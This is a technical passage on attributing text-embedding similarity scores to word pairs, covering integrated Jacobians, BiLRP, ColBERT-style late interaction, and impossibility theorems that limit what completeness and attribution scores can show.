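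Each factor depends on only one text, so the double integral separates into products of single integrals. This step would fail for a model that processes both texts together, as BERT did before Sentence-BERT, because the words of one text would affect the slopes in the other.

The method integrates along a straight line from each reference to its text. Each single integral then equals the distance between the input and the reference, multiplied by the average slope along the line. The average slopes form a table called the integrated Jacobian,

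$$J^a_{kp}=\int_0^1\frac{\partial e_k\big(r_a+\alpha(a-r_a)\big)}{\partial x_p}\,d\alpha,$$

with one row for each embedding coordinate $k$ and one column for each input number $p$. Putting the pieces together gives

$$D=\sum_{p,q}(a-r_a)_p\Big(\sum_k J^a_{kp}\,J^b_{kq}\Big)(b-r_b)_q.$$

This formula assigns a score to every pair of input numbers. If each token enters the encoder as 768 numbers, a pair of tokens has 589,824 scores. Adding these scores gives one score $A_{ij}$ for each pair of tokens.

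The same result has a simpler form. For token $i$ of the first text, let $u_i$ be the vector whose $k$-th coordinate is the sum of $(a-r_a)_p\,J^a_{kp}$ over the numbers $p$ belonging to that token. These are the scores that ordinary integrated gradients would give the token if each embedding coordinate in turn were the target. With $v_j$ defined likewise for the second text, $A_{ij}=u_i\cdot v_j$, just as in the table for "flood insurance". Integrated gradients are complete, so the vectors $u_i$ add up to $e(a)-e(r_a)$, and

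$$\sum_{i,j}A_{ij}=\big(e(a)-e(r_a)\big)\cdot\big(e(b)-e(r_b)\big)=D.$$

For the scores to add up to the similarity, the encoder must map padding to the zero vector, which ordinary encoders do not do. Möller and colleagues therefore subtract the embedding of padding from every embedding. If $e'$ is the original encoder and $r_x$ is padding of the same length as $x$, the new encoder is $e(x)=e'(x)-e'(r_x)$. Every term involving padding is then zero, so the scores add up to $f(a,b)$.

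The shift changes the similarities between texts, so the model needs further training with the shift in place. A zero vector has no direction, so the 2023 version uses the plain dot product instead of cosine similarity. In one of its examples, the matrix links "not" and "good" in one sentence with "bad" in the other, and "coffee" with "coffee". With 500 integration steps, the sum of the scores is within about 0.001 of the model's similarity of 0.82.

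The proof by Möller and colleagues guarantees only the total, though they describe the scores as provably correct and conclude that the scores explain the prediction faithfully. The two toy encoders for "flood insurance" have the same total but different cells, so a correct total does not show that the cells are right. The choice of a straight path from padding determines the cells, and another path or reference could give different ones.

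*Approximate Attributions for Off-the-Shelf Siamese Transformers* (Möller, Nikolaev and Padó, 2024), a follow-up by the same researchers, returns to cosine similarity. The researchers argue that a numerical integral never reaches the reference, so the program never has to scale a zero vector to length one. This avoids dividing by zero but does not guarantee the right total. In the toy encoder with all-zero padding, the pair scores would add up to 0 whatever the similarity, as the single-word scores did in the previous section. It is safer to compute the scores for the dot product and then divide each one by the product of the two final embeddings' lengths, because the total is then exactly the cosine similarity.

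The loss of accuracy is small if the encoder is already good at embedding. Möller and colleagues tested four versions of one encoder on 1,379 sentence pairs with human similarity ratings.

| Version | Rank correlation with ratings × 100 |
|---|---|
| Unmodified, no further training | 83.4 |
| Further training, no shift | 87.8 |
| Further training, shift, cosine similarity | 87.5 |
| Further training, shift, dot product | 86.0 |

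The fair comparison is between 87.8 and 87.5, because those two versions had the same training, and the difference is not statistically significant. The shift lowered the correlation much more in the 2023 experiments that started from RoBERTa, a language model with no earlier training for embeddings, where it was 86.1 without the adjustments and 77.7 with them. Both studies measured only sentence similarity, so they don't show how the shift affects search. The exact scores also explain only the retrained encoder, whereas a company with millions of stored embeddings usually wants an explanation of the encoder that produced them.

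### Row totals and single-word scores

The previous section used the similarity to a fixed text as a target for single-word scores, which the algebra supports. Several papers nevertheless present pair scores as necessary. Möller and colleagues write that methods such as integrated gradients are "not directly applicable" to models that compare two inputs, and Opitz and colleagues state in their survey that methods for scoring single features "do not suffice".

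Take the exact version, in which padding has a zero embedding, and add up the scores in row $i$:

$$\sum_j A_{ij}=u_i\cdot\sum_j v_j=u_i\cdot e(b).$$

Now hold text $b$ fixed and apply ordinary integrated gradients to the target $g(x)=e(x)\cdot e(b)$. The slope of $g$ for input number $p$ is $\sum_k e_k(b)\,\partial e_k(x)/\partial x_p$. The numbers $e_k(b)$ are constants, so they move outside the integral, and the score of token $i$ is

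$$\sum_{p\in i}(a-r_a)_p\sum_k e_k(b)\,J^a_{kp}=u_i\cdot e(b).$$

The sum of each row of the matrix equals the ordinary single-word score with the other text held fixed, and the sum of each column equals the score with the two texts' roles swapped. Integrated gradients therefore apply to similarity.

Hamilton, Lundberg and colleagues (2021), in *Axiomatic Explanations for Visual Search, Retrieval, and Similarity Learning*, had already taken this approach for images. They keep the query image fixed, replace parts of the retrieved image with a neutral background, and compute Shapley values for the effect on similarity. They also derive exact formulas for networks that average over image regions and compare the averages by dot product. A region's score is its feature vector minus the background, multiplied by the query image's average feature vector. The pair score has the same form but uses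 a single query region in place of the average. If the query's background is zero, adding a region's pair scores over all query regions gives its single-region score, as it does for words.

In *Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP Models with Second-Order Attributions*, Moeller, Tilli and colleagues (2024) say that single-feature methods give only limited insight into such models because they cannot show interactions between the inputs. In both toy encoders, for example, "flood" and "insurance" have row totals of 9, although one encoder matches each word with its counterpart and the other matches everything with everything. Row totals can also hide a word whose scores cancel out. If "insurance" scores +0.3 with "cover" and −0.3 with "refund", its total is zero and a single-word highlight leaves it white.

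Pair scores are therefore useful when a reader needs to see which parts of two texts correspond, for example in two versions of a contract. Moeller and colleagues show how to display them without printing a large table. The user selects a phrase in one text, the program adds up the rows for that phrase, and the totals appear as colours on the other text. Their method also works between a caption and an image, where it colours regions of the picture. For someone who only wants to know why a search returned a document, the row totals may be enough, and they take much less computation.

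### Scores for unmodified encoders

Möller and colleagues also apply the formula to encoders without shifting or retraining them. The scores then add up to the full expression $D$, including the terms that involve padding. A padding sequence should have little similarity to a real sentence, so $f(a,r_b)$ and $f(r_a,b)$ are usually close to zero. The last term, $f(r_a,r_b)$, compares one row of padding with another and is close to 1. It can be slightly lower if the texts have different lengths, because the rows of padding then differ in length too. Hence

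$$\sum_{i,j}A_{ij}\approx f(a,b)+1.$$

In one of their examples, the first sentence describes a kitten chased by a dog outside in the yard, and the second a dog running after a cat in the garden. The encoder gives them a similarity of 0.703. Their similarities to padding are 0.030 and 0.051, and the two rows of padding have a similarity of 0.987 to each other. The scores therefore add up to

$$0.703-0.030-0.051+0.987=1.609.$$

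More than half of this total comes from the similarity between two rows of meaningless tokens. The problem is worse for unrelated texts. Even with a similarity of 0, their scores would add up to about 1, so a reader would see plenty of positive colour.

The extra 1 arises because the formula multiplies the two texts' shifts away from padding. Any two real texts shift from roughly the same place, so their shifts point partly in the same direction even if their meanings are unrelated. Möller and colleagues say that nobody can predict how this shared part spreads over the cells, or whether it changes their order. They find that the approximate scores agree best with the exact ones for similar texts and in the encoder's last layers.

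They also measured the reference terms on the test sentences. The similarity between a sentence and padding was within 0.1 of zero in 85.8 per cent of cases, and the similarity between two rows of padding was below 0.9 in only 6.7 per cent. A developer can find all three terms for any pair of texts by embedding the two rows of padding, which takes two extra runs of the encoder. Printing the terms next to the matrix would make sense.

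Ordinary integrated gradients avoid the extra 1. With one text held fixed, the scores in the kitten example add up to 0.703 minus a single padding similarity. That gives 0.65 or 0.67, depending on which text is fixed. The row totals of the approximate matrix differ from these scores because they are the single-word scores for a different target, the similarity to $b$ minus the similarity to padding. Padding acts as the foil in the previous section's contrastive target, although no user would have chosen it as one.

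### From second derivatives to BiLRP

Eberle and colleagues avoid the path from padding altogether. They begin with encoders that scale with their input, so that doubling every input number doubles every embedding coordinate. Networks made only of weighted sums and rectifiers, which replace negative numbers with zero, behave in this way if they have no added constants. For such encoders, they show that the similarity is the sum of the scores

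$$R_{pq}=a_p\,b_q\,\frac{\partial^2 f(a,b)}{\partial a_p\,\partial b_q}.$$

Hessian × product is named after the Hessian, the table of second derivatives. It separates the two texts in the same way as integrated Jacobians. A program computes gradient times input for each embedding coordinate of each text, multiplies the two texts' results and sums the products over the coordinates. If the encoder's output scales with its input, its slope is constant along the line from zero to the text, so gradient times input gives the exact value of each coordinate and the total is correct.

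In deep networks, the slope at a single point can be a poor guide to a word's contribution. Eberle and colleagues point out that gradients become larger and more erratic with every added layer, and that Hessian × product inherits this noise. Their remedy is layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP. LRP starts with the value of one output and passes it down through the network, layer by layer. Each unit distributes its amount among the units that feed it, in proportion to what each contributed:

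$$R_j=\sum_k\frac{q_{jk}}{\sum_{j'}q_{j'k}}\,R_k.$$

Here $q_{jk}$ is the contribution of unit $j$ to unit $k$ in the layer above, normally the value of $j$ multiplied by the weight of the connection. If a unit has a relevance of 8 and its two inputs contributed 3 and 1, those inputs receive relevances of 6 and 2.

Contributions with opposite signs can produce exaggerated scores. If two inputs contributed 3 and −2 to a unit with a relevance of 1, they receive scores of 3 and −2, both larger in size than the relevance being shared. Eberle and colleagues use a variant that multiplies positive weights by $1+\gamma$. With $\gamma=0.25$, the contributions become 3.75 and −2, and the inputs receive about 2.14 and −1.14, which are smaller in size but still add up to 1. With $\gamma=0$, the method gives the same results as Hessian × product.

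The version for two texts is called BiLRP. In principle, it passes relevance down between pairs of units, one from each copy of the network. For two 300-token texts with 768 numbers per token, that would mean about 53 billion pairs in every layer. Eberle and colleagues prove that separate LRP runs give exactly the same answer:

$$A_{ij}=\sum_{k=1}^{h}\mathrm{LRP}_i(e_k,a)\;\mathrm{LRP}_j(e_k,b),$$

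where $h$ is the number of embedding coordinates and $\mathrm{LRP}_i(e_k,a)$ is the relevance that token $i$ receives for coordinate $k$. This is again a dot product of two word shares. The row totals are therefore again single-word scores, this time the ones that LRP gives with the other text held fixed.

Eberle and colleagues developed BiLRP for images, including scanned astronomical tables from early modern textbooks. Vasileiou and Eberle (2024), in *Explaining Text Similarity in Transformer Models*, adapted it to text encoders, whose layers contain operations that break the simple proportional rule. One is layer normalisation, which subtracts the average of a token's numbers and divides by their spread. Doubling a token's vector also doubles its spread, so the output stays the same. The slope in that direction is zero, so gradient times input gives scores that add up to zero however large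 the output is. Vasileiou and Eberle treat the spread as a constant during the backward pass, which reduces the operation to a weighted sum, so the scores add up to the output again.

They handle self-attention similarly. The attention weights depend on the tokens, but the backward pass treats them as constants and credits each token only for the content it supplied. Suppose that in "river bank flooded", the word "river" makes "bank" attend more to "flooded". The rule credits "flooded" for the extra water-related meaning that "bank" picks up, and gives "river" no credit for directing attention there. This is one way to settle the problem of shared contributions from the first section. The contributions still add up correctly, but they leave out part of the effect of "river".

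Another rule covers GeLU, a smooth relative of the rectifier, and assigns relevance according to the size of the unit's values. All other layers use the plain proportional rule, with $\gamma=0$. In text encoders, therefore, BiLRP differs from Hessian × product because of these special rules, not the increased positive weights. Its totals come much closer to the similarity than those of Hessian × product but do not match it exactly. Vasileiou and Eberle attribute the remaining gap to constants that the network's layers add, which belong to no token. BiLRP also did better than Hessian × product when they tested it on a matching task with known answers.

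### What the scores cost

All these methods need a separate set of word shares for every embedding coordinate. BiLRP therefore runs one backward pass per coordinate for each text. With a 768-coordinate encoder, that is 1,536 passes for a pair of texts. Vasileiou and Eberle report about two minutes per pair on an older graphics processor with 12 gigabytes of memory. An encoder with 4,096 coordinates, such as Qwen-8B, requires 8,192 passes per pair.

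Integrated Jacobians require this calculation at every step of the path. With 50 steps and 768 coordinates, computing them directly takes 76,800 backward passes per pair of texts.

| Method | Backward passes for $h$ coordinates and $N$ steps | With $h=768$, $N=50$ |
|---|---|---|
| Hessian × product | $2h$ | 1,536 |
| BiLRP | $2h$ | 1,536 |
| Integrated Jacobians | $2hN$ | 76,800 |
| Integrated gradients for both texts, single words only | $2N$ | 100 |

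As the last row shows, the row-total result lets a program compute the shifted encoder's row and column totals in 100 passes, without the 76,800 passes it needs for the cells.

Several shortcuts reduce the computation needed for pair scores. A text's shares do not depend on the text it is compared with, so a program can store and reuse them. Comparing one query with 100 documents then takes 101 sets of shares instead of 200. Eberle and colleagues also shortened their image network's embeddings by randomly projecting them onto 100 coordinates, which they found detailed enough.

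Deletion offers a cheaper route, which also works when only the final embeddings are available. For words $i$ and $j$, one can multiply the change in the first embedding when $i$ disappears by the change in the second when $j$ disappears:

$$\big(\hat e(a)-\hat e(a_{\setminus i})\big)\cdot\big(\hat e(b)-\hat e(b_{\setminus j})\big).$$

Here $\hat e$ is the embedding scaled to length one. Scoring all 90,000 pairs between two 300-token texts takes 602 runs of the encoder. The scores have the same weaknesses as leave-one-out and do not in general add up to the similarity. Hamilton and colleagues instead extend Shapley values to pairs, which makes the scores add up correctly, and estimate them from random subsets. In tests on small networks, their estimator needed about a tenth as many evaluations as earlier sampling methods.

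The number of steps that integrated Jacobians need depends strongly on how many layers back the calculation goes. Möller and colleagues traced similarities back to different layers of a sentence encoder based on the MPNet model. At layer nine, 50 steps brought the total to within about 0.005 of the similarity. Layer seven took 1,000 steps to reach an error of about 0.002. For earlier layers, the error had not begun to settle after 2,500 steps, the most their equipment allowed. A RoBERTa model with as many layers had an error of only about 0.01 at the input, so a developer has to check the error for each encoder.

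The layers that take little compute to explain are also the ones whose vectors are least tied to individual words. A score for "kitten" at layer nine is a score for the vector at that word's position, which also contains a good deal of information from the rest of the sentence. Möller and colleagues, who use layer nine for much of their analysis, list this among the limitations of their method.

The choice of layer also changes the colours. In one example from the 2023 study, the word "poorly" reverses the meaning of a sentence. Its scores show a negative contribution to the similarity at layers seven and eleven, but not at the output layer. Across 1,000 sentence pairs, 38 per cent of the scores were negative at layer eleven, compared with only about 5 per cent at the output layer. One likely reason is that only averaging remains after the output layer, and training for embeddings tends to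 pull a text's token vectors together. Vectors that point in similar directions have positive dot products, whatever the words mean.

*Similar, but why?* (Opitz, Michail and colleagues, 2026) introduces XPLAINSIM, a Python package that scores pairs of words by computing integrated Jacobians for unmodified encoders. It supports most current embedding models, including multilingual and search models, though unusual designs may need extra code. Anyone can use and change it under the GPLv3 licence. Because the raw matrices are often rather flat, the package can also reduce them to a few links between words. It includes two other tools that explain similarity without attribution. One trains embeddings with separate sections for aspects such as the names in a text, and the other compares graphs of sentence meaning.

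Opitz and colleagues warn that pair scores take too much computation to use on long texts without further adaptation. They say the scores add up to approximately the similarity. But for an encoder with padding as its reference, the scores from the 2024 formula add up to the similarity plus about 1, so users should check the total before reading a pair's score as a fraction of the similarity.

### Models whose score is already a sum of matches

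Some search models make pair scores unnecessary, because they never reduce a text to a single vector. The best known is ColBERT, which Omar Khattab and Matei Zaharia introduced in 2020. It encodes the query and the document separately and keeps one vector for each token. The two texts meet only in the final score, hence the name "late interaction":

$$s(q,d)=\sum_i\max_j\;\cos(x_i,y_j),$$

where $x_i$ is the vector of the $i$-th query token and $y_j$ that of the $j$-th document token. Each query token finds its best match in the document, and the score is the sum of these best matches. The program can highlight them at no extra cost, and they add up exactly, with no reference input or path. The price is storage, since a 300-token abstract needs 300 vectors instead of one.

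With average pooling, by contrast, every pair of tokens contributes to the dot product. *Where Does Authorship Signal Emerge in Encoder-Based Language Models?* (2026), a study of models that recognise a writer's style, compares both designs with an intermediate one that averages the vectors within short runs of tokens and then finds the best match between runs. A highlight for this intermediate design would link phrases instead of words.

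For each query word, late interaction counts only the best match in a document, so a document with five good matches scores no higher than one with a single match of the same strength. To test whether this discards useful information, Edy, Conti and Macé (2026) examined 201 failed searches in *Working Notes on Late Interaction Dynamics*. They found no consistent pattern in the remaining similarities that would have helped find the right document.

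The tests showed a bias towards long documents. In an encoder that reads from left to right, adding text to the end of a document leaves the earlier vectors unchanged, so each query token has more candidates and its best match can only improve or stay the same. The wrong documents that the left-to-right model returned tended to be considerably longer than the right ones. Two models that read in both directions had the problem mainly with exceptionally long documents. A highlighted match in a long document may therefore be only the best of several hundred chance candidates. In that case, the highlight still reflects the score correctly, but the score is weak evidence that the document is relevant.

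Two token vectors can also match because of the surrounding words. Suppose the query is "rain", with the vector (0, 6), and the document is "river bank". In the toy encoder with self-attention, "river" gives "bank" the same vector as "rain". Their cosine is then 1, and the program may well colour "bank". Without "river", the cosine would be only 0.45. The highlight correctly shows which vectors produced the score, but a reader will take it to mean that the encoder associates banks with rain. The warning from Opitz and colleagues about matching last-layer vectors also applies to BERTScore, a measure of translation quality that matches token vectors in both directions.

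This is probably more misleading for common words than for rare ones. *A White Box Analysis of ColBERT* (2020) finds that the vectors of a rare word point in nearly the same direction in different contexts. ColBERT also tends to favour exact matches more for rare words than for common ones, and training for search makes it favour exact matches of the rarest words even more. A highlighted link between two occurrences of an unusual surname is therefore likely to reflect a match on the name itself.

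Another search model, COIL, matches only identical tokens. *An Analysis on Matching Mechanisms and Token Pruning for Late-interaction Models* (2024) calls this hard matching, as opposed to ColBERT's soft matching. The links are easy to read, but COIL would find none between "flood insurance" and "storm cover". Each token's vector still depends on its context, so the strength of a link can come from the surrounding words. Identifying those words would require tracing the matched vectors back to the input with LRP or integrated gradients, which adds computation that late interaction otherwise avoids.

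## What mathematics shows about the limits of attribution

Möller and colleagues conclude that integrated Jacobians are faithful because, for a suitably retrained encoder, the scores add up exactly to the similarity. If that inference were sound, we could check a highlight by adding up its scores, without running experiments.

### One total, many breakdowns

The "not good" example from the section on single words shows that a total does little to determine the individual scores. The scores in every row below add up to the target of −0.6.

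| Rule | "not" | "good" |
|---|---|---|
| Add "not" first | 0 | −0.6 |
| Add "good" first | −1.6 | +1 |
| Shapley values | −0.8 | +0.2 |
| Equal split | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| Give "not" an arbitrary 5 | +5 | −5.6 |

Requiring the scores to add up to the similarity sets only one equation, so all the scores but one can take any value. In the matrix for two 300-token texts, 89,999 of the 90,000 scores are free. Splitting the similarity equally among the scores shows especially clearly why a correct total is a poor test. A program can compute this split from the similarity alone, without looking inside the encoder, and the total is exactly right. Integrated Jacobians do worse on this test because their computed totals are always slightly off.

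The difference between the total and the similarity therefore measures only how accurately the program approximated the integral. Opitz and colleagues recommend the exact version of the method to users who need "a statement of how trustworthy the explanations are", but this difference does not provide one.

Readers also rarely take in the whole sum, because they look mostly at the darkest cells. For each of 1,000 sentence pairs, Möller and colleagues added up the 5 per cent of scores with the largest absolute values. These came to 77 per cent of the similarity on average, but with a standard deviation of 133 percentage points, because large positive and negative scores cancel. To bring the standard deviation below 5 points, they had to include at least 78 per cent of the scores.

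Completeness is still useful because it rules out scores that miss a real change altogether. Together with three other conditions, it also singles out the Shapley values for single words. *Faith-Shap* (Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar, 2022) explains that the pair versions of these four conditions don't determine a single set of scores. Suppose a target is 1 when a text contains all three words of "kick the bucket" and 0 otherwise. Shapley-Taylor, one extension of Shapley values, gives each of the three pairs a score of 1/3 and each single word 0. Faith-Shap, which chooses the scores that best approximate the target over all subsets of words, gives each pair 1/2 and each single word −1/6. Both sets of scores add up to 1, and both methods satisfy all four conditions for pairs.

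### What a score tells a user about changing the input

People often read a score as a prediction of what would happen if that part of the input were different. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that scores from a large family of methods cannot be read this way in general. Its examples include a loan applicant wondering whether a higher credit score would help, and a doctor wondering whether a classifier relies on a watermark in an X-ray.

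Let $f$ be the model, $x$ the input, $x'$ the reference input and $\Phi_j$ the score of the $j$-th input number. The family consists of methods that are complete, so that the scores add up to $f(x)-f(x')$, and also linear. A method is linear if it handles models without interactions one input at a time. When $f(x)=\sum_j f_j(x_j)$, the score of the $j$-th number must be the score that the method would give it for $f_j$ alone. For such models, the two properties together force

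$$\Phi_j=f_j(x_j)-f_j(x'_j).$$

Integrated gradients and Shapley values have both properties. However, Bilodeau and colleagues point out that integrated gradients are complete only under smoothness conditions that the original statement omitted. Encoders with smooth units such as GeLU should meet these conditions.

The last formula uses the value of $f_j$ at only two points, so the values in between don't affect the result. The following example uses two networks whose outputs depend on a single number and change linearly between the values shown.

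| Input number | 0 (reference) | 2 | 3 (actual) | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output of network A | −1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Output of network B | −1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

The number gets a score of $0-(-1)=1$ in both networks, but raising it from 3 to 4 raises the output of A and lowers the output of B. If A had an output of 0 at the reference, the number's score in A would be 0, even though A's output would still rise just as steeply around 3. A positive score therefore does not mean that increasing a feature increases the output, and a feature with a score of zero can still affect the output.

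The theorem turns this into a general limit on inference. A user has two hypotheses about how the output behaves near the actual value, such as "rising" and "falling", and must choose between them from the scores. Specificity is the probability that the user correctly keeps the first hypothesis, taken for the worst model that fits it. Sensitivity is the probability that the user correctly rejects the first hypothesis, taken for the worst model that fits the second. For every complete and linear method and every decision rule,

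$$\text{specificity}+\text{sensitivity}\le 1.$$

A user who ignores the scores and tosses a coin gets exactly 1. To prove the theorem, Bilodeau and colleagues construct a pair of models like A and B for any two hypotheses. Both models produce the same score, so the user rejects the first hypothesis with the same probability $h$ for each. The user is then right about A with probability $1-h$ and about B with probability $h$, which add up to 1.

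The proof makes two assumptions. First, the reference lies outside the range of changes that interests the user, as 0 lies outside the range from 2 to 4. Second, the class of possible models contains functions that follow either hypothesis inside the range and are piecewise linear outside it. Large enough ReLU networks can reproduce any piecewise linear function, so they meet the second assumption.

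Network B is contrived, and trained networks might not resemble it. To address this, Bilodeau and colleagues analysed a simple class of curves, $ax^n-x$ with $a$ drawn from a normal distribution, and calculated that at $x=1$ the sign of the score contradicts the slope at least a quarter of the time. They also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five of tables and three of images, none of which contained text. For 20 inputs per network, they checked whether the scores predicted the direction in which a feature moved the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that feature at all. Integrated gradients and SHAP, a widely used implementation of Shapley values, performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients and two other local methods sometimes did much better on the tables, but no method did well on the images.

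Attribution scores can still be correct for some questions despite the theorem. The score of 1 in the example is the correct answer to a different question, which is how much the output rises between the reference and the actual value. Gradients predict the effect of a small enough change. The theorem does not apply to leave-one-out because that method is not complete, and leave-one-out always correctly measures the effect of removing a word. The theorem also does not apply to BiLRP, because BiLRP's totals are only approximate and its scores depend on how the network is built as well as on what it computes. This does not show that BiLRP does any better.

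For linear models, all the usual methods describe the model's behaviour correctly, but readers can still misinterpret the scores. Suppose a company called Severn Water prints its name on its letters. A linear model estimates whether a letter is about water by counting "water" and subtracting the count of "Severn", which cancels the letterhead. The negative score for "Severn" is faithful to the model, but a reader will probably conclude that letters from Severn Water tend to be about other things, although the company may write about water as often as anyone else. Statisticians call such a word a suppressor variable. *Explainable AI needs formalization* lists Shapley values, integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation among the methods that give suppressors non-zero scores.

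Bilodeau and colleagues advise users to state exactly what they want to know and then run the model on changed inputs until they have the answer. They prove that this works for detecting whether a feature matters, provided the output cannot change too abruptly. In their example, a user wants to know whether a 5 per cent change in ten watermark pixels can move the output by more than 1 per cent. About 20,000 runs detect such an effect more than 90 per cent of the time, with no false alarms. For one pixel, their formula gives five runs. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that can change together.

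### Similarity to a fixed text

Bilodeau and colleagues' result extends to embeddings, although they do not discuss them. If one text is held fixed, the similarity is an ordinary function of the other text, and integrated gradients are complete and linear for that function. Each token enters the encoder as several hundred numbers instead of one, but their appendix covers groups of numbers. It remains unclear whether a similarity can behave as badly as network B, since it has to come from comparing two outputs of the same encoder.

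It can. Let $F$ be the output of either network in the table, and let an encoder turn a text into the two numbers $(1,\,1-F)$. The fixed text has a value of 5 for the relevant input number, where both networks output 1, so its embedding is $(1,0)$. The cosine similarity is then

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+(1-F)^2}}.$$

With either encoder, the similarity is 0.45 at the reference and 0.71 at the actual value, so the score is 0.26. Raising the number from 3 to 4 raises the similarity to 1 with the first encoder and lowers it to 0.45 with the second. Pair scores don't distinguish the encoders either, because they are products of the two texts' word shares, which depend only on embeddings that are the same for both encoders.

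People edit texts by replacing words rather than by nudging the numbers in a stored vector, and a more direct argument applies to replacements. In the earlier example of two letters to a council, suppose an officer wants to know whether the similarity would fall if one letter asked for a bus stop instead of a cycle lane. Integrated gradients are computed from inputs on the line between padding and the original letter, and Shapley values from versions of the letter with some of its words missing. Neither method runs the encoder on a letter containing "bus stop", so a flexible enough encoder could give that letter any similarity without changing any of the attribution scores.

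This does not show that trained encoders behave so erratically. An encoder trained on many millions of texts probably treats similar words similarly, which would make scores more informative than the worst case suggests. Only experiments can show whether it does, because completeness does not imply it. The officer can also make the replacement and embed the letter again, which takes one run. Trying all 30,000 tokens of a vocabulary at one position takes 30,000 runs, still fewer than the backward passes that integrated Jacobians can need for one pair of texts.

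### When retraining changes the ranking

A second impossibility theorem concerns a set of models instead of a single one. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) proves that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete when the features are collinear, meaning strongly correlated. A ranking is faithful to a model if it puts feature $j$ above feature $k$ whenever the model relies more on $j$. It is stable if it stays the same for every model in the set. It is complete, in a sense unrelated to sums, if it puts one feature of every pair above the other.

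The features are columns in a table, such as income and debt-to-income ratio in credit data. A column's importance is a global figure, such as its average absolute Shapley value over many applicants. The models are trained on the same task with different random seeds. If the two columns carry nearly the same information, one model may rely more on income and another more on the debt-to-income ratio. A complete ranking has to put one column above the other, and a stable ranking has to keep that order for both models, so the ranking is unfaithful to one of the models.

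That is essentially the whole proof, which Caraker and colleagues also checked in the proof language Lean. It assumes that there are models that rank the features in opposite orders. Correlation alone does not guarantee this. Caraker and colleagues derive it for features that are interchangeable in the data and a training procedure that favours neither. When two features differ enough in their real effect on the outcome, the ranking can become stable. At a correlation of 0.5, a modest difference in effect stopped the ranking from flipping. At a correlation of 0.9, the paper's results are inconsistent. For the same difference in effect, the ranking flipped in 48 per cent of cases in one experiment and in none in another. In a survey of 77 public datasets, 68 per cent had unstable rankings. Caraker and colleagues propose averaging the importances over 25 or more models and reporting ties between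 interchangeable features.

The paper also describes the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues as a proof that no attribution method can be both complete and linear. This is a mistake, since integrated gradients and Shapley values have both properties.

If one encoder relies more on "cycle" and another more on "lane" in the same letter, no single ranking of the two words is faithful to both encoders. But the theorem concerns interchangeable columns, and "cycle" and "lane" differ in meaning and frequency, so it does not show that retraining would reverse their order. Caraker and colleagues call their extension to very large neural networks conjectural. They also argue that explanations of single inputs are at least as unstable on average as global rankings, but they assume that averaging over inputs leaves the gap between two features unchanged. This may not hold in texts, where one word can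 matter far more than another in one sentence and far less in the next.

The closest measurement comes from *Signal or noise?*, which compares networks that classify electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity). The networks differed only in their random seeds and all performed well, but the correlation between their attribution maps averaged only 0.52. The paper takes this as a reason to doubt the maps, but equally accurate networks can compute different things, and faithful maps of them should then differ. If an embedding provider released a new encoder and its highlights agreed this weakly with the old ones, that would not prove either set wrong, but it would be a problem for anyone who had presented the old highlights as facts about the texts.

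### The reference input is part of the question

Even when the encoder and method are fixed, the scores depend on the reference input. The toy encoder that averages fixed word vectors is a simple example. The target is the water coordinate of "river bank flooded", and each row uses a different reference vector in all three positions.

| Reference vector | river | bank | flooded | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
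| (0, 0) | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| (0, 3) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| (0, 6) | 0 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

The score for "bank" can be positive, neutral or negative depending on the comparison, and every row is complete. The first row shows why the text is more related to water than an input of zeros. The second compares the text with one in which every word is as related to water as "bank" is.

Real encoders offer several possible references. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) lists zeros, padding tokens, the average of all stored vectors and mask tokens, and warns that scores are reliable only if the choice is appropriate. A mask token marks a hidden word that BERT and similar models learn to guess during training. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021) gets eight versions of integrated gradients by combining two references, two numbers of steps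 and two forms of the output.

The usual advice is to choose a reference for which the model's output is close to zero. In *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (2024), a language model's output for a row of 100 tokens was 0.07 with mask tokens and 1.12 with padding tokens, so only the row of masks came close to zero. For a single token, the output was about 1.4 with either. The paper suggests that training may have changed the padding vector. *Sequential Integrated Gradients* (2023) also prefers the mask token, but for nearly the opposite reason, because it treats the padding vector as untrained, which means the vector could happen to lie close to some words and far from others.

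An output near zero is not enough to make a reference suitable either. Sundararajan and colleagues note that someone could doctor a photograph of a different object until a classifier's score for "elephant" was zero. If that photograph were the reference, the attributions would partly reflect the doctoring. When the output is a similarity score, zero only means that the reference's embedding is at right angles to that of one particular text, and the same reference may be close to the next text in the search results.

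Mask tokens are a suitable reference for models that saw many of them in training. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) uses a mask reference for that reason and points out that models trained to read from left to right have no equivalent. Such models have never learned to treat zeros or padding as missing information. This is a serious problem for text embeddings because many recent encoders were built from left-to-right models. Encoders derived from BERT have a mask token, but their later embedding training typically uses complete texts, so the token may no longer be neutral.

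*Sequential Integrated Gradients* computes each word's score with a reference in which only that word is masked, rather than replacing the whole text at once. Since nothing else changes along the path, completeness means that the word's score equals the entire difference between the full text and the text with that word masked. With enough steps, the method therefore gives the same result as leave-one-out with a mask in place of a deletion, and leave-one-out needs no gradients. The scores no longer add up to a common total, but each one describes an input that the encoder can actually receive.

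### Whose score is it at a middle layer?

Completeness holds at every layer of an encoder, so it is easy to mistake a middle-layer score for a word score. In the toy encoder, "river" changes the vector of "bank" from (6, 3) to (0, 6). After that step, the water coordinate of 5 splits into 2 for "river", 2 for "bank" and 1 for "flooded". Shapley values for the stored input vectors, with zeros for absent words, are 2.5, 1.5 and 1. Both lists add up to 5, but they differ because the middle-layer scores count toward "bank" the whole unit of water that "river" and "bank" produce together.

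If one layer swapped the vectors of "river" and "bank", the scores computed after it would still add up correctly, but the scores for those two vectors would each highlight the wrong word. Trained encoders probably do nothing this extreme, since the original token can usually still be recognised from its last-layer vector, but checking the sum would not reveal it if they did.

Möller and colleagues justify middle-layer scores by saying that the vectors in those layers still correspond to the input tokens or their contexts. They say the scores explain which parts of that layer's vectors the model uses, which is a narrower claim than a highlight on a word suggests. Tracing the scores back to earlier layers reduces the mixing, but the early-layer totals for the MPNet encoder did not settle. With an encoder like that, a developer with limited equipment has to choose between accurate totals for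 blended vectors and inaccurate totals for words.

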